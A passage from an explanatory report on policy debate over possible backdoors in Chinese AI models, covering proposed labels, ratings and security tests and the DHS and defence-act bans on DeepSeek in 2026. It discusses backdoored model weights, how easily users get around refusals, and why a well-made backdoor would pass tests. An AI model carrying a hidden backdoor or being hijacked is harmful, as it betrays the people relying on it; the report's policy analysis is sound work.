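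Fedasiuk acknowledges that labels will catch "the negligent, not the indifferent", and that no certificate can guarantee that a model has no backdoor. The safety tests Fedasiuk suggests measure how easily users can get around a model's refusals, not whether it has a backdoor. Fedasiuk also cites Protect AI's 352,000 suspicious findings as evidence that backdoors in weights are already common, but those findings concerned unsafe code in files.

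Fedasiuk also argues that developers can train censorship out of a model after its release, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), which summarises a Rest of World article. People can check whether this training has removed censorship, but not whether it has removed an unknown backdoor.

In the same article, Hussein Abbass, who teaches AI at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, suggests something like film ratings, in which each country would classify models by the uses they suit. This fits the two deployments well, since a model could be rated for summarising documents offline but not for managing cloud accounts. But the raters would have the same difficulty as any other auditor. They would also have to decide whether a rating still applied after someone compressed or retrained the model.

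Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors but thinks policymakers should judge models by evidence and use. The main example is Hugging Face's investigation of the OpenAI break-in, where GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, worked after American models had refused. A ban on Chinese models would have made GLM 5.2 unavailable. Sherman wants tests, based on the experience of security professionals, that measure how easily an attacker can hijack a model and how often it writes vulnerable code.

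Such tests would help compare ordinary weaknesses, but a model with a well-made backdoor would pass them. This is the best argument for giving the developer's country some weight. Fedasiuk points out that China's National Intelligence Law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence work, which gives a buyer a reason for suspicion before any test. The law isn't evidence that a particular model has a backdoor. Judging a model by how it will be used avoids much of this dispute, because keeping an agent away from cloud accounts limits the damage wherever the developer is based.

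### Rules in force in late 2026

American federal rules mostly depend on who made the model. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reported in October that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products immediately. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order dates from July 24, but the government published it only on October 20. The order also bars new purchases and covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology, but it doesn't apply to the agencies' national security systems.

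Most of the department's stated reasons concern DeepSeek's servers in China and its phone app, and running the weights locally avoids both. The department also warns that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which could apply to a local copy. An agency can request an exception if it has a compelling reason, such as work it couldn't otherwise do. The department encourages agencies to monitor traffic, keep more logs and add controls against exfiltration until they have removed the products. A private company could take the same steps.

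Military rules are broader. Section 1532 of the defence act for 2026 bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer, or China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The ban extends to contractors, and the Secretary of Defense can grant waivers case by case, for example for scientific research, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The law firm Freshfields compares the ban to the 2019 restrictions on Huawei equipment and says it applies to work on contracts with defence or intelligence agencies. A contractor therefore needs to know who developed its coding model and any base model it was built on.

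Fedasiuk wrote in April that Virginia, Texas and New York already had their own bans, and that Congress was considering two bills to restrict Chinese AI across the federal government.

The DHS order doesn't stop private businesses or individuals in the United States from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). Under the federal rules, the law firm could keep its summariser, and the software company could keep its agent unless it used the agent for federal work. South Korea has restricted DeepSeek on government computers since February 2025.
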